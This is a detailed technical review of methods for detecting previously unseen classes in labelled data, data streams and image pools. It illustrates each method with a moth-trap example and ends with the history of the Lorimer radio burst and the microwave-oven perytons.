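Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, object that even ordinary bell curves violate Garg and colleagues' conditions, because their tails overlap everywhere. They replace the requirement for separate regions with an assumption about how the classes are related. One known class serves as the baseline, with density $f_1$, and every other class, including the new one, has the density

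$$f_k(x)=f_1(x)\,e^{\alpha_k+\beta_k^{\top}\varphi(x)}.$$

The user chooses the features $\varphi(x)$, which can be the measurements themselves. The baseline can have any shape, so the classes don't have to follow bell curves.

The moths fit this model. With the smallest species as the baseline, the exponent is $6x-138$ for the middle species and $18x-522$ for a fourth species that averages 38 mm. The false "new class" that included a tenth of the ordinary moths doesn't fit, because no single exponent of this form produces a mixture of several species. The assumption therefore rules out this alternative, which more data could not rule out.

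Liu and colleagues prove that the data determine all the shares and densities if three conditions hold:

- every $\beta_k$ is different from the others and from zero, so that no two classes have the same distribution;
- the new class has a share greater than zero;
- the features have finite variance, and none of them is redundant.

They fit the model much like RAEDDA, alternating between computing each test item's class probabilities and re-estimating the parameters, here with a logistic regression. This procedure can also converge to a poor solution, so they recommend trying several starting points.

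They simulated three known classes and a new one that made up 40 percent of the test data, using 1,200 training and 1,200 test items. Over 1,000 repetitions, the new method's estimate of the new class's share had a typical error of 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. Its 95 percent confidence intervals for that share contained the true value 94 to 95 percent of the time. The simulated data fit the model exactly, which favours the new method.

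A test on mobile phones did not have this advantage. Liu and colleagues trained the model on phones from three price ranges and left out the most expensive range, which made up 40 percent of the test set. The model estimated the unseen share at 41.4 percent, with an interval from 38.7 to 44.2. PULSE came slightly closer, with 38.8 percent, but it put one of the known price ranges at 36.8 percent when the correct figure was 20 percent. The model classified 94.5 percent of the phones correctly, compared with 78.9 percent for PULSE.

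Neither test is very informative about the first few examples of a class. The second condition assumes that a new class exists, and the theory behind the intervals doesn't cover a share of exactly zero, so an ecologist with three strange moths can't use such an interval to decide whether there is a new species at all. Like AMDA, the model doesn't represent noise separately.

### When the known classes change as well

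Both methods also assume that the known species look the same in the test data as in training. If a warm summer makes every moth larger, the surplus of long wings could be mistaken for a new species. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that strong positivity is then no longer enough. For any algorithm, some cases satisfy strong positivity and have a perfect classifier, yet the algorithm does no better than chance on average.

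CoLOR instead requires that new and known classes can be perfectly separated, and that known classes appear in the test data only where the training data also have examples. The largest moths may become more common, but none may be larger than the training distribution allows. The method tries many possible values for the share of test items that come from new classes. It keeps the version that flags the most test items while flagging less than 1 percent of the training items.

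A test of CoLOR used photographs of scenes. The known classes were indoor scenes, in different proportions in the training and test data, and the new class was a type of outdoor scene that made up about 7 percent of the test data. A random new photograph got a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one 98 percent of the time with CoLOR, 91 percent with a classifier trained to tell training data from test data, and 73 percent with PULSE. When the proportions of indoor scenes did not change, the figures were 100, 100 and 82 percent.

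Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the size of the new class and found that existing methods became much worse at detecting it as its share fell. CoLOR was more robust, but the false alarm rate it allows would matter for a very rare class. If it flags 1 percent of ordinary moths, it will raise about ten false alarms in a catch of 1,000 that contains only ten moths of the new class.

### Predictions that can include "something new"

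Good–Turing can also help with a single observation. Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label at least, say, 90 percent of the time. The guarantee requires a complete list of labels, and it requires the labelled items and the new item to be exchangeable, which means that any order of arrival is equally probable. If half of all new items have labels that nobody has seen, sets of familiar labels can include the right one at most half the time.

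Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, restore the guarantee by adding a "joker", which stands for every label not yet seen. The method includes the joker unless it can reject the hypothesis that the item's label is new. The simplest test of this hypothesis uses the p-value

$$\psi_0=\frac{f_1+1}{n+1},$$

which is nearly the Good–Turing estimate. A small value means that new labels are rare. A more powerful version takes the item's features into account by counting only the singletons that look at least as much like the common classes as the item does. If the item looks more like them than any singleton does, the p-value falls to its minimum of $1/(n+1)$.

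Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled pictures of up to 2,000 people. It reached the target of 80 percent at every sample size. The standard method fell short in small samples, where many test pictures showed people who had not appeared before, and did better as the sample grew. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar "everything else" label for answers that a language model hasn't yet generated.

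The guarantee is an average over all items, so it offers little protection to a rare class. With 12 singletons among 999 moths, the simple p-value is 1.3 percent. If the ecologist allows a 2 percent error for new labels, the method can leave out the joker every time and still meet its target, but it will then miss every new species.

Exchangeability also excludes a species that arrives only after the ecologist has collected the training data, as in Denti and colleagues' ecosystem. The method doesn't account for noise either. Xie and colleagues treat a new label as an ordinary label that hasn't come up yet, and suggest that future work could let the method abstain on genuine outliers. Without that option, it would assign the joker to both the malformed moth and the first member of the fourth species.

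## Watching clusters grow in a data stream

When the first member of a new class arrives, a method can set it aside and judge it after more observations have come in. This suits a data stream, in which observations keep arriving, as with network traffic or the nightly catch of a light trap. Stream methods store unfamiliar observations in a buffer, cluster its contents repeatedly, and declare a new class once a cluster meets their criteria. Because the buffer has limited space, they also have to discard some observations.

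### 2SND: two stages and a ring buffer

Gruhl and Sick (2016), in *Detecting Novel Processes with CANDIES*, describe a method for machines and networks that sensors monitor. They model the known classes as a Gaussian mixture and look for new classes in two ways, depending on whether these appear far from the known ones or overlap them. An earlier algorithm of theirs, 2SND (two-stage novelty detector), handles the distant ones. For each observation $x$ with $D$ measurements, it works as follows:

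1. **Distance test.** Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the centre of every component. If all of these exceed
$$\rho=F^{-1}_{\chi^2_D}(\alpha),$$
the observation is suspicious. Here $F^{-1}_{\chi^2_D}$ is the quantile function of the chi-squared distribution, so a fraction $\alpha$ of a component's own members lie within the limit. The default is 0.95.
2. **Storage.** Put the suspicious observation in a ring buffer with 100 places. When the buffer is full, the newest entry replaces the oldest.
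3. **Linking.** Find its nearest neighbour in the buffer. If that lies within the link radius $\varepsilon$ (2 by default), the observation joins the neighbour's cluster, or the two start one. Other stored observations within the radius join as well, which can merge clusters.
4. **Verdict.** Once a cluster has ten members, declare a new class.
5. **Update.** Fit a Gaussian mixture to the cluster, add it to the model, and clear its members from the buffer. If a new component largely overlaps an old one, merge the two.

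An expert can name the new class, or the software can give it an arbitrary label. Until then, 2SND assigns every suspicious observation to a known class.

At the light trap, the new records at 37.6, 38.1 and 38.4 mm would immediately form a cluster, which would still need seven more records. The mistyped 2.6 mm record would remain on its own until newer entries replaced it.

The linking step resembles density-based clustering but is more lenient. DBSCAN requires a core point with enough neighbours, while 2SND requires only a chain of linked points. For example, 2SND would link ten moths spaced 2 mm apart into a cluster 18 mm long and declare a new class.

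Another difficulty is that the distance test, at its default setting, flags one in 20 ordinary moths as suspicious. If the fourth species makes up 1 percent of an otherwise clean catch, about 83 of the 100 places hold members of known species. About 14 of those are large members of the largest species, just above 34 mm and mostly within a millimetre of one another. They would qualify as a new class, and with a radius of 2 mm they would probably link to the real newcomers too.

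Raising $\alpha$ to 0.999 largely solves this, since the newcomers then fill about nine-tenths of the buffer, but it also makes a nearby class harder to find. If a new species averaged 34.5 mm, the test would flag 71 percent of its members at the default setting and 21 percent at 0.999.

### A separate test for classes that overlap

2SND can't detect a new class whose members look like ordinary members of a known one. To detect such a class, CANDIES adds a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether recent observations follow the distribution the model predicts.

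Each component gets its own detector with a sliding window of recent observations. When an observation passes the distance test, CANDIES assigns it to one component at random, with probabilities proportional to the components' densities at that point. The detector divides the distances from the component's centre into bands that should be equally full. If band $i$ contains $b_i$ observations and should contain $e_i$, the test statistic is

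$$t=\sum_i\frac{(b_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}.$$

The detector reports a new class when $t$ exceeds a threshold that it should exceed only 1 percent of the time if nothing has changed. Because $t$ fluctuates, Gruhl and Sick suggest averaging it over recent observations. With the default settings, the window holds 100 observations and each of 19 bands should contain about five of them.

The test uses only distances because comparing whole distributions would take too long on a fast stream. Using only distances makes it rather insensitive. Suppose half the moths in the window for the largest species, which averages 32 mm, belong to a new species that averages 31 mm. A single test would raise the alarm only about 4 percent of the time. A moth that is 1 mm too short counts the same as one that is 1 mm too long, so the surplus of short moths barely changes the result.

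Even a correct alarm shows only that the mixture has changed, not which samples belong to the new class. Gruhl and Sick left updating the model to future work.

To handle noise in 2SND, they rely on the argument from likeness. They illustrate it with a simulation in which uniform noise surrounds one known and one new class, and 2SND locates the new class correctly. The overlap test is more vulnerable to noise, which raises $t$ even when there is no new class. They correct for this by setting the bands from training data that contain similar noise, which requires knowing the noise beforehand.

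### How many attacks before detection?

Gruhl and Sick tested CANDIES on network connections from the KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition. They ran five experiments, each with a different kind of attack as the new class. CANDIES learned from 5,000 normal connections and then processed a stream of 10,000, a quarter of which were attacks. They reduced each connection's 41 attributes to six.

The comparison method, CSND, keeps a single running value that falls when too many observations lie far from the known components. Once the value drops below a threshold, CSND retrains on the last 500 observations without checking whether the strange ones resemble one another. The table gives the average number of attack records each method processed before it detected the new class.

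| Attack | CANDIES | CSND |
|---|---|---|
| ipsweep | 40.4 | 1,063.4 |
| neptune | 50.6 | 1,043.0 |
| nmap | 85.0 | 1,173.2 |
| satan | 19.4 | 1,151.8 |
| smurf | 37.2 | 1,041.4 |
| Average | 46.5 | 1,094.6 |

CANDIES was more than 20 times as fast as CSND, and Gruhl and Sick attribute this to its use of clusters. Part of the difference may come from CSND's settings, since its running value changes in very small steps. Larger steps would make CSND react sooner, but probably with more false alarms.

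After detection, CANDIES classified 97.2 percent of connections correctly, compared with 91.4 percent for CSND and 98.4 percent for a classifier trained on the attacks from the start. On average, it updated its model 1.4 times per experiment, when one update would have been ideal, and added 3.2 components for a single kind of attack. Counting components would therefore have overestimated the number of new classes.

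Gruhl and Sick acknowledge that serious flaws make the data set unsuitable for evaluating real intrusion detectors, but they consider it good enough for testing whether a method notices something new. It is an easy test of waiting for a cluster to grow, though, because attacks were so common. If the distance test had flagged every attack and 5 percent of the normal traffic, attacks would have filled about 87 percent of the buffer. The experiment also had no separate category of noise, so it can't measure how often CANDIES would mistake noise for a new attack.

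### Cohesion and separation

Older stream methods use the same basic procedure but different criteria for a new class. Spinosa, Carvalho and Gama introduced one of the first such methods in *Olindda* (2007) and extended it in *Novelty detection with application to data streams* (2009). OLINDDA starts with a single "normal" class. It stores unknown observations in a short-term memory, groups them with k-means (a method that divides data around a chosen number of centres), and either merges each group with a similar known one or adds it as new.

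In *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (2009), Masud, Gao and colleagues, who developed a rival method, object to two of OLINDDA's assumptions. OLINDDA draws a spherical boundary around the normal data, and it requires a new class to be at least as dense as the normal class. Under the density requirement, a moth species with unusually variable wings would never qualify as a new class, however many specimens the trap caught.

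Their own method, ECSMiner, compares distances instead. It divides the stream into chunks of 2,000 observations and trains a classifier on each chunk once the labels are available. Six such classifiers vote on new observations. Each one summarises its training data as about 50 spheres, and an observation outside all the spheres of all six classifiers goes into the buffer. For a buffered observation $x$, ECSMiner then computes

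$$q\text{-NSC}(x)=\frac{\bar D_{\text{known}}(x)-\bar D_{\text{out}}(x)}{\max\bigl(\bar D_{\text{known}}(x),\,\bar D_{\text{out}}(x)\bigr)}.$$

$\bar D_{\text{out}}(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $q$ nearest neighbours in the buffer, and measures cohesion. $\bar D_{\text{known}}(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to the $q$ nearest members of the closest known class, and measures separation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if $x$ is closer to other buffered observations than to any known class. ECSMiner declares a new class if more than $q$ buffered observations have positive values with respect to every classifier. By default, $q$ is 50.

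Suppose $q=2$ and the two largest known moths measure 34.3 and 34.5 mm. The 38.1 mm newcomer is on average 0.4 mm from the other two newcomers and 3.7 mm from those known moths, so its value is 0.89. The malformed 44 mm moth is on average 5.75 mm from its two nearest newcomers and 9.6 mm from the known moths, so its value is also positive, at 0.40. It would count as evidence for the new species, though it looks nothing like the others. The criterion only tests whether an observation is closer to the buffer than to the known classes, which can be true of an isolated observation that lies beyond a real new class.

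In practice, ECSMiner saves time by grouping the buffer with k-means and computing one value for each group. This might separate the malformed moth from the newcomers, but the moth's group would still have a positive value and add to the total.

Masud and colleagues compared ECSMiner with two adaptations of OLINDDA, one with a separate model for each known class and one with a single model for all of them. They used the network data and a collection of forest descriptions. These are the results with decision trees as the classifiers:

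| Error | ECSMiner | OLINDDA, separate models | OLINDDA, single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: new-class members missed | 1.0% | 13.2% | 96.9% |
| Network: known items called new | 0.9% | 4.3% | 0.03% |
| Forest: new-class members missed | 0.2% | 30.7% | 70.1% |
| Forest: known items called new | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

ECSMiner missed far fewer members of new classes, although on the forest data it had the most false alarms. It also had the help of correct labels, which an unattended light trap wouldn't provide. The label of every observation arrived 1,000 observations later, so ECSMiner only had to do without labels for the most recent 1,000. It could postpone classifying an item for at most 400 observations.

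The third well-known method, *MINAS*, allows for several known classes and several new ones. It summarises the known classes as many small clusters, and treats a new cluster as something new if its centre is more than a threshold distance from theirs. ECSMiner, by contrast, groups all the new classes it finds at one time together as "novel" until their labels arrive.

All these criteria require the new class to form its own cluster. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) point out that such methods fail when a change in the data doesn't produce a new cluster. They also note that distances become less informative as the number of measurements per data point grows.

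### What a limited buffer forgets

A full buffer with 100 places holds the last 100 unfamiliar observations. If 5 percent of unfamiliar observations come from a new class, the buffer will hold about five members of that class at a time. The chance that it holds at least ten at any given moment is 2.8 percent, so a minimum cluster size of ten will usually prevent the class from being recognized.

As old entries leave and new ones arrive, the buffer should eventually hold ten members of the class at once by chance. On average this takes about 1,100 unfamiliar observations, compared with 200 if the buffer kept every entry. For a class that supplies 2 percent of the entries, it takes about 400,000 on average, compared with 500 if the buffer kept every entry.

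A 2 percent share of the buffer is realistic for a rare species. If 5 percent of records are noise and a new species makes up 0.1 percent of the catch, that species supplies about 2 percent of the unfamiliar records. The ecologist would expect to need about eight million moths to get ten specimens into the buffer at the same time, although the trap would catch ten in about 10,000 moths. These figures ignore noise that happens to join the cluster.

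One benefit of forgetting old records is that a ring buffer's sample stops growing, so noise can't keep accumulating until it passes a fixed cutoff. In a buffer that holds 100 records, a minimum of ten works like a relative cutoff of 10 percent. If noise is spread evenly over 100 regions, it would take about 1.5 million noisy records on average before the buffer held ten from the same region at once.

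ECSMiner removes observations from its buffer once they are more than one chunk old, so a class must supply more than 50 members within about 2,000 observations, or 2.5 percent of the stream. A class with a 1 percent share would supply about 20 and almost never qualify. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that ECSMiner misses a class with too few members in a chunk, and found that values of $q$ from 20 to 100 worked best in their tests.

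In a ring buffer, doubling the rate at which unfamiliar observations arrive halves the time each one stays, so a burst of faulty records can push out the early members of a new class. An age limit keeps observations for the same length of time during a burst, but it discards old ones even when there is plenty of room.

When ECSMiner removes an item it hasn't yet classified, it uses its current classifiers to assign the item to a class. If these classifiers haven't learned the new class, ECSMiner records the first members of that class as members of a known one.

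The ecologist has little reason to accept such losses. If her trap catches 500 moths a year and 6 percent are unfamiliar, the buffer grows by only 30 records a year, and she could keep them all indefinitely. She would then need a cutoff that rises with the amount of noise. Keeping every record may not be possible on a busy computer network.

### Discovered, kept waiting or ignored

Until a cluster qualifies, the methods above don't distinguish between observations worth keeping and observations to discard. Space or age determines what they forget. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, propose to make this a separate decision. A "novelty manager" checks the quality of each cluster and sorts it into one of three sets:

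- **discovered**, for clusters good enough to become new classes;
- **buffer**, for clusters that should wait for more data;
- **ignored**, for clusters that aren't worth keeping.

Unlike the size rule, this allows a case to stay unresolved. The ecologist could postpone a decision on the three newcomers while discarding the record of 2.6 mm.

The version Jafarzadeh and colleagues built is simpler than the proposal. It starts clustering once it has collected more than 250 unfamiliar images, and considers only clusters with more than 20 members. It then measures how widely each cluster's members are spread and uses a small classifier to reject clusters that probably mix several categories. Images in rejected clusters stay in memory, along with images that belong to no cluster. The implementation therefore has no working rule for ignoring images, so noise can accumulate.

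They tested it on streams of 5,000 photographs, half from known classes and half from new ones. The score for the last 1,000 images of each stream combines accuracy on the known classes with the quality of the clusters for the new ones. The table compares versions of the same classifier with and without the novelty manager.

| New classes | Images in each | With manager | Without manager |
|---|---|---|---|
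| 5 | 500 | 0.594 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.404 | 0.460 |

The manager helped considerably when each new class had hundreds of images, but made the results worse when each had only 50. This is likely because the system must wait until more than 20 images of a class have landed in the same cluster before it can learn that class, and a class with 50 images has supplied only about 40 by the time the scored part begins.

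The system still accepted some bad clusters. Without the quality check, it accepted groups of images that had little in common except that each was another's nearest neighbour. With the check, it learned one class of tree trunks and another of treetops, although the official labels sorted the trees by species. Those clusters were cohesive and large enough, so neither waiting longer nor raising the minimum size would have corrected them. They reflected a real pattern rather than noise, but not one the user wanted as a class.

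### OWADD: new classes with a 5 percent share

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) proposes OWADD, a method that stores reconstruction errors instead of the unfamiliar observations themselves. OWADD trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error tends to be larger for observations unlike the training data. OWADD keeps up to 1,000 of these errors in a buffer. Each error is a single number, so this saves a lot of memory when the observations have many measurements.

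To detect changes in the stream, OWADD draws 30 errors from the buffer and 30 from the latest chunk, and tests whether the recent ones are larger. It does this 15 times and reports a change if more than 30 percent of the tests are significant. To recognise members of new classes, it estimates how common each size of error was in the first chunk and labels an observation unknown if the size of its error was uncommon.

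The experiments, published in May 2026, used 1,950 simulated streams. Each stream began with two known classes and had 40,000 observations, each with 50 measurements, in chunks of 200. In the change-detection task, new classes had shares of 5 to 30 percent. No other task used shares as low as 5 percent, which is about ten new observations per chunk. Komorniczak found that new classes were easier to detect when their share was higher, and that OWADD was competitive with six other detectors. But a detector could succeed in this task by reporting that something had changed, without identifying any members of the new class.

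In the recognition task, new classes always had a 20 percent share. The table shows two sets of streams with five new classes each, one with poorly separated and one with well-separated classes. "New" is the percentage of new-class observations that the method recognised as unknown, and "known" is the percentage of known-class observations that it accepted.

| Method | Poorly separated: new | Poorly separated: known | Well separated: new | Well separated: known |
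|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 42.1 | 80.8 | 92.1 | 84.3 |
| ECSMiner | 47.3 | 73.1 | 99.6 | 68.6 |
| MINAS | 5.8 | 97.0 | 80.2 | 97.0 |

ECSMiner found nearly all members of the well-separated new classes but rejected about three in ten observations from known classes. MINAS made few false alarms but missed almost every member of the poorly separated classes. OWADD ranked first on the average of the two kinds of accuracy over all the streams, although its lead over ECSMiner wasn't statistically significant. Komorniczak gave the other methods correct labels for the first chunk only and didn't update the methods afterwards, so ECSMiner ran without the later labels it was designed to use.

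These streams contained known classes, new classes and, in the change-detection task, shifts in the known classes, but none included noise as a separate category. OWADD would also have difficulty separating a new class from noise, because it relies on a single score for each observation and doesn't check whether the unknown observations form a group.

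## Faults that repeat and classes that stay rare

Waiting for a cluster to grow works only if members of a new class accumulate and noise stays scattered. Either condition can fail. A jammed calliper that keeps reading 38 mm produces a growing cluster that contains no new species, and a species that enters the trap once in ten years may never produce a cluster.

### Sorting a pool in which everything has a class

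Generalized category discovery relies heavily on similarity. *Category Discovery*, a survey by He, Liu and Han (2025), defines the task as assigning every image in an unlabelled pool to a class, given labelled images of the known classes. The pool mixes known and new classes, whereas the older task of novel category discovery assumes that it contains only new ones.

Both tasks usually assume that every image belongs to some class, and most methods also need the number of classes in advance. The ecologist would have to know that the trap held exactly one new species, and the method would have to assign the malformed moth to one of the four species. *MedXplore* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the task to medical images because new and rare diseases keep emerging, but it also assumes that the total number of classes is known.

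SimGCD, a standard method, gives each class a prototype, a point in the network's feature space, and assigns each image to the most similar prototype. Labelled images guide the position of the prototypes for known classes. The prototypes for new classes depend only on similarity among unlabelled images, so a fault that makes images resemble one another should harm these prototypes most.

### When a quarter of the images share a fault

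In November 2026, Wang tested this on five image collections in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*. In each run, Wang applied one kind of fault, such as blur, fog or sensor noise, at the strongest setting to a random quarter of the pool and left the labelled images clean. The table shows the overall accuracy, in percent, of SimGCD and Wang's own method, Robust-GCD, averaged over the faults tested on each collection.

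| Collection | SimGCD, clean pool | SimGCD, a quarter corrupted | Robust-GCD, a quarter corrupted | SimGCD's extra loss on new classes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 97.0 | 59.4 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
| Mixed objects, 100 classes | 82.2 | 51.8 | 71.6 | 22.8 |
| Birds | 61.1 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 6.9 |
| Cars | 49.7 | 33.4 | 49.1 | 3.6 |
| Aircraft | 54.6 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 0.7 |

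SimGCD lost between 14.5 and 37.6 points. If it had misclassified every corrupted image and classified the clean ones as accurately as before, its accuracy on new classes would have fallen by a quarter of its original value. The last column shows how much further it fell. In the ten-class collection, SimGCD correctly classified 98 percent of new-class images when the whole pool was clean, but only 59 percent of clean new-class images when the pool also contained corrupted ones. Its accuracy on clean images of known classes did not fall in that collection, presumably because labels kept the prototypes of those classes from shifting.

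Wang also checked which images the corrupted ones were grouped with, using the 100-class collection with sensor noise. In the original network's features, every corrupted new-class image had another corrupted image as its nearest neighbour, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. SimGCD then gave these images their own prototypes, and none were grouped with the clean images of their class.

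That pool contained 7,500 corrupted images but only 500 images of each new class. The corrupted images could therefore easily form clusters as large as a real class, and those clusters would pass the size rule.

Similar errors can occur in undamaged images. *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) notes that large pretrained networks favour certain visual patterns, which can create spurious links between images and lead to wrong provisional labels.

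An important limit of Wang's experiment is that the corrupted images keep their true class. A blurred warbler still counts as a warbler, and a method gets credit only for labeling it as one. A method that set all the blurred images aside would get no credit, although an ecologist might be happy with that result. The results show that faulty images can form clusters, but not how often a method would report such a cluster as a new class if it could also call it noise.

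### Estimating the fault from the pool

Robust-GCD tries to work out what the fault is and then teaches the classifier to recognise images that have it:

1. **Score the quality of each image.** Measure noise, contrast, saturation, brightness and two kinds of sharpness, and compute a Mahalanobis distance from the clean labelled images.
2. **Estimate how many images are corrupted.** Give each pool image a p-value $p_i$, roughly the fraction of clean labelled images that look at least as odd. For clean images these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them should exceed 0.5. With $N$ images, the estimated corrupted share is
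$$\hat\rho=1-\frac{|\{i:p_i>0.5\}|}{0.5\,N}.$$
3. **Identify the fault.** Take that share of the pool, starting with the oddest images. Apply 18 kinds of artificial fault, each at five strengths, to the labelled images, and choose the one that makes them most like the suspects.
4. **Train on copies with the same fault.** Add corrupted copies of the labelled images, with their labels. Later, add corrupted copies of the pool images that the classifier has most confidently assigned to each new class.

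If 375 of 1,000 images have p-values above 0.5, for example, about 750 should be clean and 250 corrupted. In the pools where a quarter of the images were corrupted, estimates of the corrupted share ranged from 18 to 27 percent. The method identified the right kind of fault in all 47 pools and the right strength in 41.

Robust-GCD recovered 43 to 96 percent of the overall accuracy that SimGCD had lost. In the trial with sensor noise, it grouped 39 percent of the corrupted new-class images with the clean images of their class.

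The order of the training steps matters when looking for new classes. In the same trial, adding only the corrupted copies of labelled images raised accuracy on corrupted known-class images from 3 to 61 percent. Accuracy on corrupted new-class images fell from 8 percent to zero, probably because the classifier assigned them to known classes. Adding corrupted copies of new-class images then raised it to 37 percent. Training a classifier on a fault only through known classes can therefore hide new-class images that have the same fault.

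The method also gives suspect images less weight early in training and restores their full weight by the halfway point. When half the pool had sensor noise, this raised new-class accuracy from 45 to 56 percent. Trimming, by contrast, leaves suspect images out of the final fit.

Each of Wang's results comes from a single run. Overall accuracy improved in 38 of the 39 combinations of collection and fault, so the main result is unlikely to be luck, but differences of a few points are less certain. The method may also lower new-class accuracy when the data has no faults. On the clean 100-class pool, it scored 76.4 percent on new classes, compared with 82.9 for SimGCD.

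The method also needs a fairly good imitation of the fault. Wang left one kind of distortion, glass blur, out of the library and had the method imitate it with adjustable blur, noise and warping. This worked reasonably well for the birds, where accuracy on corrupted images of known classes reached 48 percent, but in the 100-class collection that accuracy stayed below 5 percent.

The usual way of scoring these methods can also overstate their accuracy. After training, the evaluator matches the classifier's outputs to the true classes in whichever way gives the most correct answers. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier puts 46 images of a new class in a known class and 44 images of that known class in the new one. The classifier gets only 12 right, but the evaluator can swap the two class names and count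 90 as correct.

This scoring method can inflate new-class accuracy by as much as 25.63 points on Herbarium19, a collection of pressed plants, though the effect was negligible on the ten-class collection. Robust-GCD uses the same scoring, so its new-class figures for closely related birds, cars and aircraft may be too high.

### Methods that push clusters towards equal size

A rare class, unlike a common fault, may have too few members to form a cluster. Many discovery methods make this worse by favouring clusters of similar size. Zhao and Han (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under the Long-Tailed Distribution*, point out that k-means, which many of these methods use, assumes clusters of roughly equal size. The discovery method UNO divides its provisional labels evenly among the classes.

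Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoGCD*, use a softer version. If $\bar p_k$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ over a batch of images, training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

along with its other objectives. This term is lowest when all the classes are equally common. For the three known moth species at 33 percent each and the fourth at 1 percent, it is −1.14. If the classifier moves ordinary moths into the fourth species until each has 25 percent, the term improves to −1.39.

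Ma and colleagues found that the term helped even on Herbarium19, a very unbalanced collection of 683 species. Like other real collections, it has a few common classes and many rare ones. Overall accuracy was 44.5 percent with the term, 36.2 percent with the term at a twentieth of its usual weight, and 29.4 percent without it.

The equal-size term helps because clustering can otherwise put most of the images into a handful of clusters, which describes 683 species even less accurately than equal shares do. Ma and colleagues add that the term is only a preference, so the user can weaken it for unbalanced data. But overall accuracy mostly reflects the common species, so the test doesn't show what happened to species with only a few specimens. Their clusters are the ones the term is most likely to fill with members of other species.

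Rare classes also make it harder to tell how many classes there are. ProtoGCD estimates the number by trying different values and multiplying two scores for each. One is accuracy on the labelled images, which falls if the value is too high because some of those images end up in surplus classes. The other measures how well the centres of known classes agree between labelled and unlabelled data. It falls if the value is too low because images from new classes end up in known ones.

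For Herbarium19 the estimate was 603 species, 80 too few. It also depended on how long Ma and colleagues trained each trial model, rising from 571 after one pass through the data to 724 after seven. An error of 80 species could leave out every rare new class that a botanist cares about.

Zhao and Han instead count density peaks, which are images whose surroundings are at least as dense as those of each of their nearest neighbours. They remove peaks that share too many neighbours with another peak, so that a common class isn't counted several times. A small class can have its own peak, so clusters don't have to be equal in size, but the class still needs enough members to fill most of a neighbourhood. If the method uses ten neighbours and a species has three specimens, most of each specimen's neighbours belong to other species. A repeated fault can also create a peak.

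Hoang (2025), in *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery*, likewise objects that existing methods get their good results on artificially balanced data, and uses the neighbourhoods of images to give rare classes more attention in training. Methods like this one handle small classes within a pool better, but they don't add a category for noise.

ProtoGCD has an outlier detector, where "outlier" means an image from a class that appears only after training. The detector gives each image an unfamiliarity score, such as energy. In one test, the classifier had learned 100 classes, half of them from unlabelled images. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of images from those classes, the detector also accepted 45 percent of the outliers on average. Like other unfamiliarity scores, the one it uses can't show which of the rejected images are noise.

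### One radio burst and 46 imitations

Astronomers have had to deal with a rare class and a repeated fault at the same time. The problem was the same, although people made the judgements instead of a classifier.

The Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded a very bright flash in 2001, which *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (2007) announced. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024) recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that an undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, found it while inspecting plots of archived data. Narkevic could sort most signals into interference, known pulsars (spinning stars that emit regular pulses) and signals too faint to judge, but the flash, which became known as the Lorimer burst, fitted none of these categories.

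The main evidence for a distant source was the burst's dispersion. Radio waves that cross space pass through a thin gas of electrons, which delays low frequencies more than high ones. The delay in seconds is about

$$\Delta t\approx 4150\left(\nu_{\text{lo}}^{-2}-\nu_{\text{hi}}^{-2}\right)\times\text{DM},$$

where the frequencies $\nu$ are in megahertz and DM, the dispersion measure, reflects how many electrons lie along the path. The burst had a DM of 375, which delays a signal at 1,200 MHz by 0.39 seconds relative to one at 1,500 MHz. That was about ten times what the Milky Way should produce in that direction.

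Lorimer and colleagues reported no repeat of the burst in 90 hours of further observation, though *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts* (2022) gives the figure as 40. The 2022 paper describes two remaining explanations, a one-off flash from the distant universe or some obscure interference. According to *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019), astronomers knew of no other signal like it for several years, so any rule that requires a minimum number of similar examples for a new class would have called it an anomaly.

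Then *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins* (2010) reported 16 pulses that clearly came from Earth but had a similar sweep in frequency. Astronomers named these pulses perytons and by 2015 had found 46 at Parkes, mostly with a DM near 200 or 400. An algorithm that clustered these signals by DM would probably have reported the perytons as a new class and might have added the Lorimer burst to the group near 400.

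*Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) traced the cause. Parkes had recently installed a monitor for radio interference, and in one week of January 2015 the telescope picked up three perytons. Each time, the monitor recorded a signal between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, a range that microwave ovens use. An identical monitor 400 km away recorded a similar signal for only one of the three, which Petroff and colleagues judged a coincidence. A telescope in India was watching the same patch of sky during the third peryton and detected nothing, so the source had to be local.

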